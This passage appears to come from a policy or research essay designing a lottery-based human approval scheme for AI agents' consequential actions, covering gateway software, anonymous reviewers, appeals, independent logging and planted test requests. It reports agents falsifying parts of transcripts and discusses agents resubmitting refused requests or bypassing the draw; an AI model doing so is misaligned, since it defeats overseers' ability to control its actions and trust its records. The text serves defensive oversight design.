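The scheme first needs a written rule on which actions require approval. It also needs software between the agent and its tools that blocks those actions unless there is a record of the draw and the approval. Yan built software of this kind that uses an AI model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 unseen tools, the model agreed with human labels on the main type of action 90% of the time. The company would therefore need to have people check the labels and to send unclear cases to review, which would add to the workload.

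The draw should take place only after the agent's request is final, and the reviewer's name should stay hidden until the action is complete or the refusal is on record. This protects reviewers from the kind of pressure AISI observed. But nobody outside can then point out a conflict of interest in time, so the draw operator has to check for conflicts beforehand. Reviewers would have to send any questions to the agent through an anonymous channel, which takes longer than a conversation.

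If an agent resubmits a refused request, or makes a new one with the same purpose, it should go back to the first reviewer. The agent will sometimes have to wait for that person's next shift. Honest reviewers can also be wrong, so there should be an appeal, but an appeal gives a harmful request another chance of reaching captured reviewers. If four of the 20 reviewers in a pool are captured, a harmful request has a 20% chance of approval without an appeal, and about 28% if a majority of three other reviewers can overturn a refusal. For an irreversible action, the company could require three approvals from the start and allow no appeal, which would take three times the labour.

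Each request should go into a numbered log, together with the list of eligible reviewers, the result of the draw, the decision and what the agent then did. Someone other than the agent and its operator has to keep the log. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Storing the log would cost little, but it would contain confidential business and personal information and take a lot of work to read. METR's investigators had more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

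An outside organisation should run the draw in a way that lets others recompute the result, as a court can. The organisation would charge a fee and need access to some confidential information, and the AI agents would have to stop if its system failed. Whoever keeps the log should compare the agents' actions with the draws to catch requests that never reached the draw.

Control over the pool matters most, because the other safeguards can't make up for a pool in which most reviewers are captured. Managers should not be able to add or remove reviewers at will. Some reviewers could come from other organisations and serve fixed terms, with pay that doesn't depend on how much they approve. Outsiders need vetting and training, and where few people understand the work, the pool will be small. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting a request, as conferences do when assigning papers, would then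 make assignments less predictable but send some requests to less expert reviewers. If AI models serve as reviewers, all copies of one model should count as one member of the pool.

Planted requests can reveal which reviewers approve by habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad requests to the queue and measuring how many of them the reviewers catch. Out of 20, a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about three, while one who catches 90% would catch 18. The tests take up reviewers' time, and someone has to keep writing new ones. The tests are also much better at finding careless reviewers than corrupt ones, since a corrupt reviewer can refuse every planted request and still approve the one they are paid to let through.
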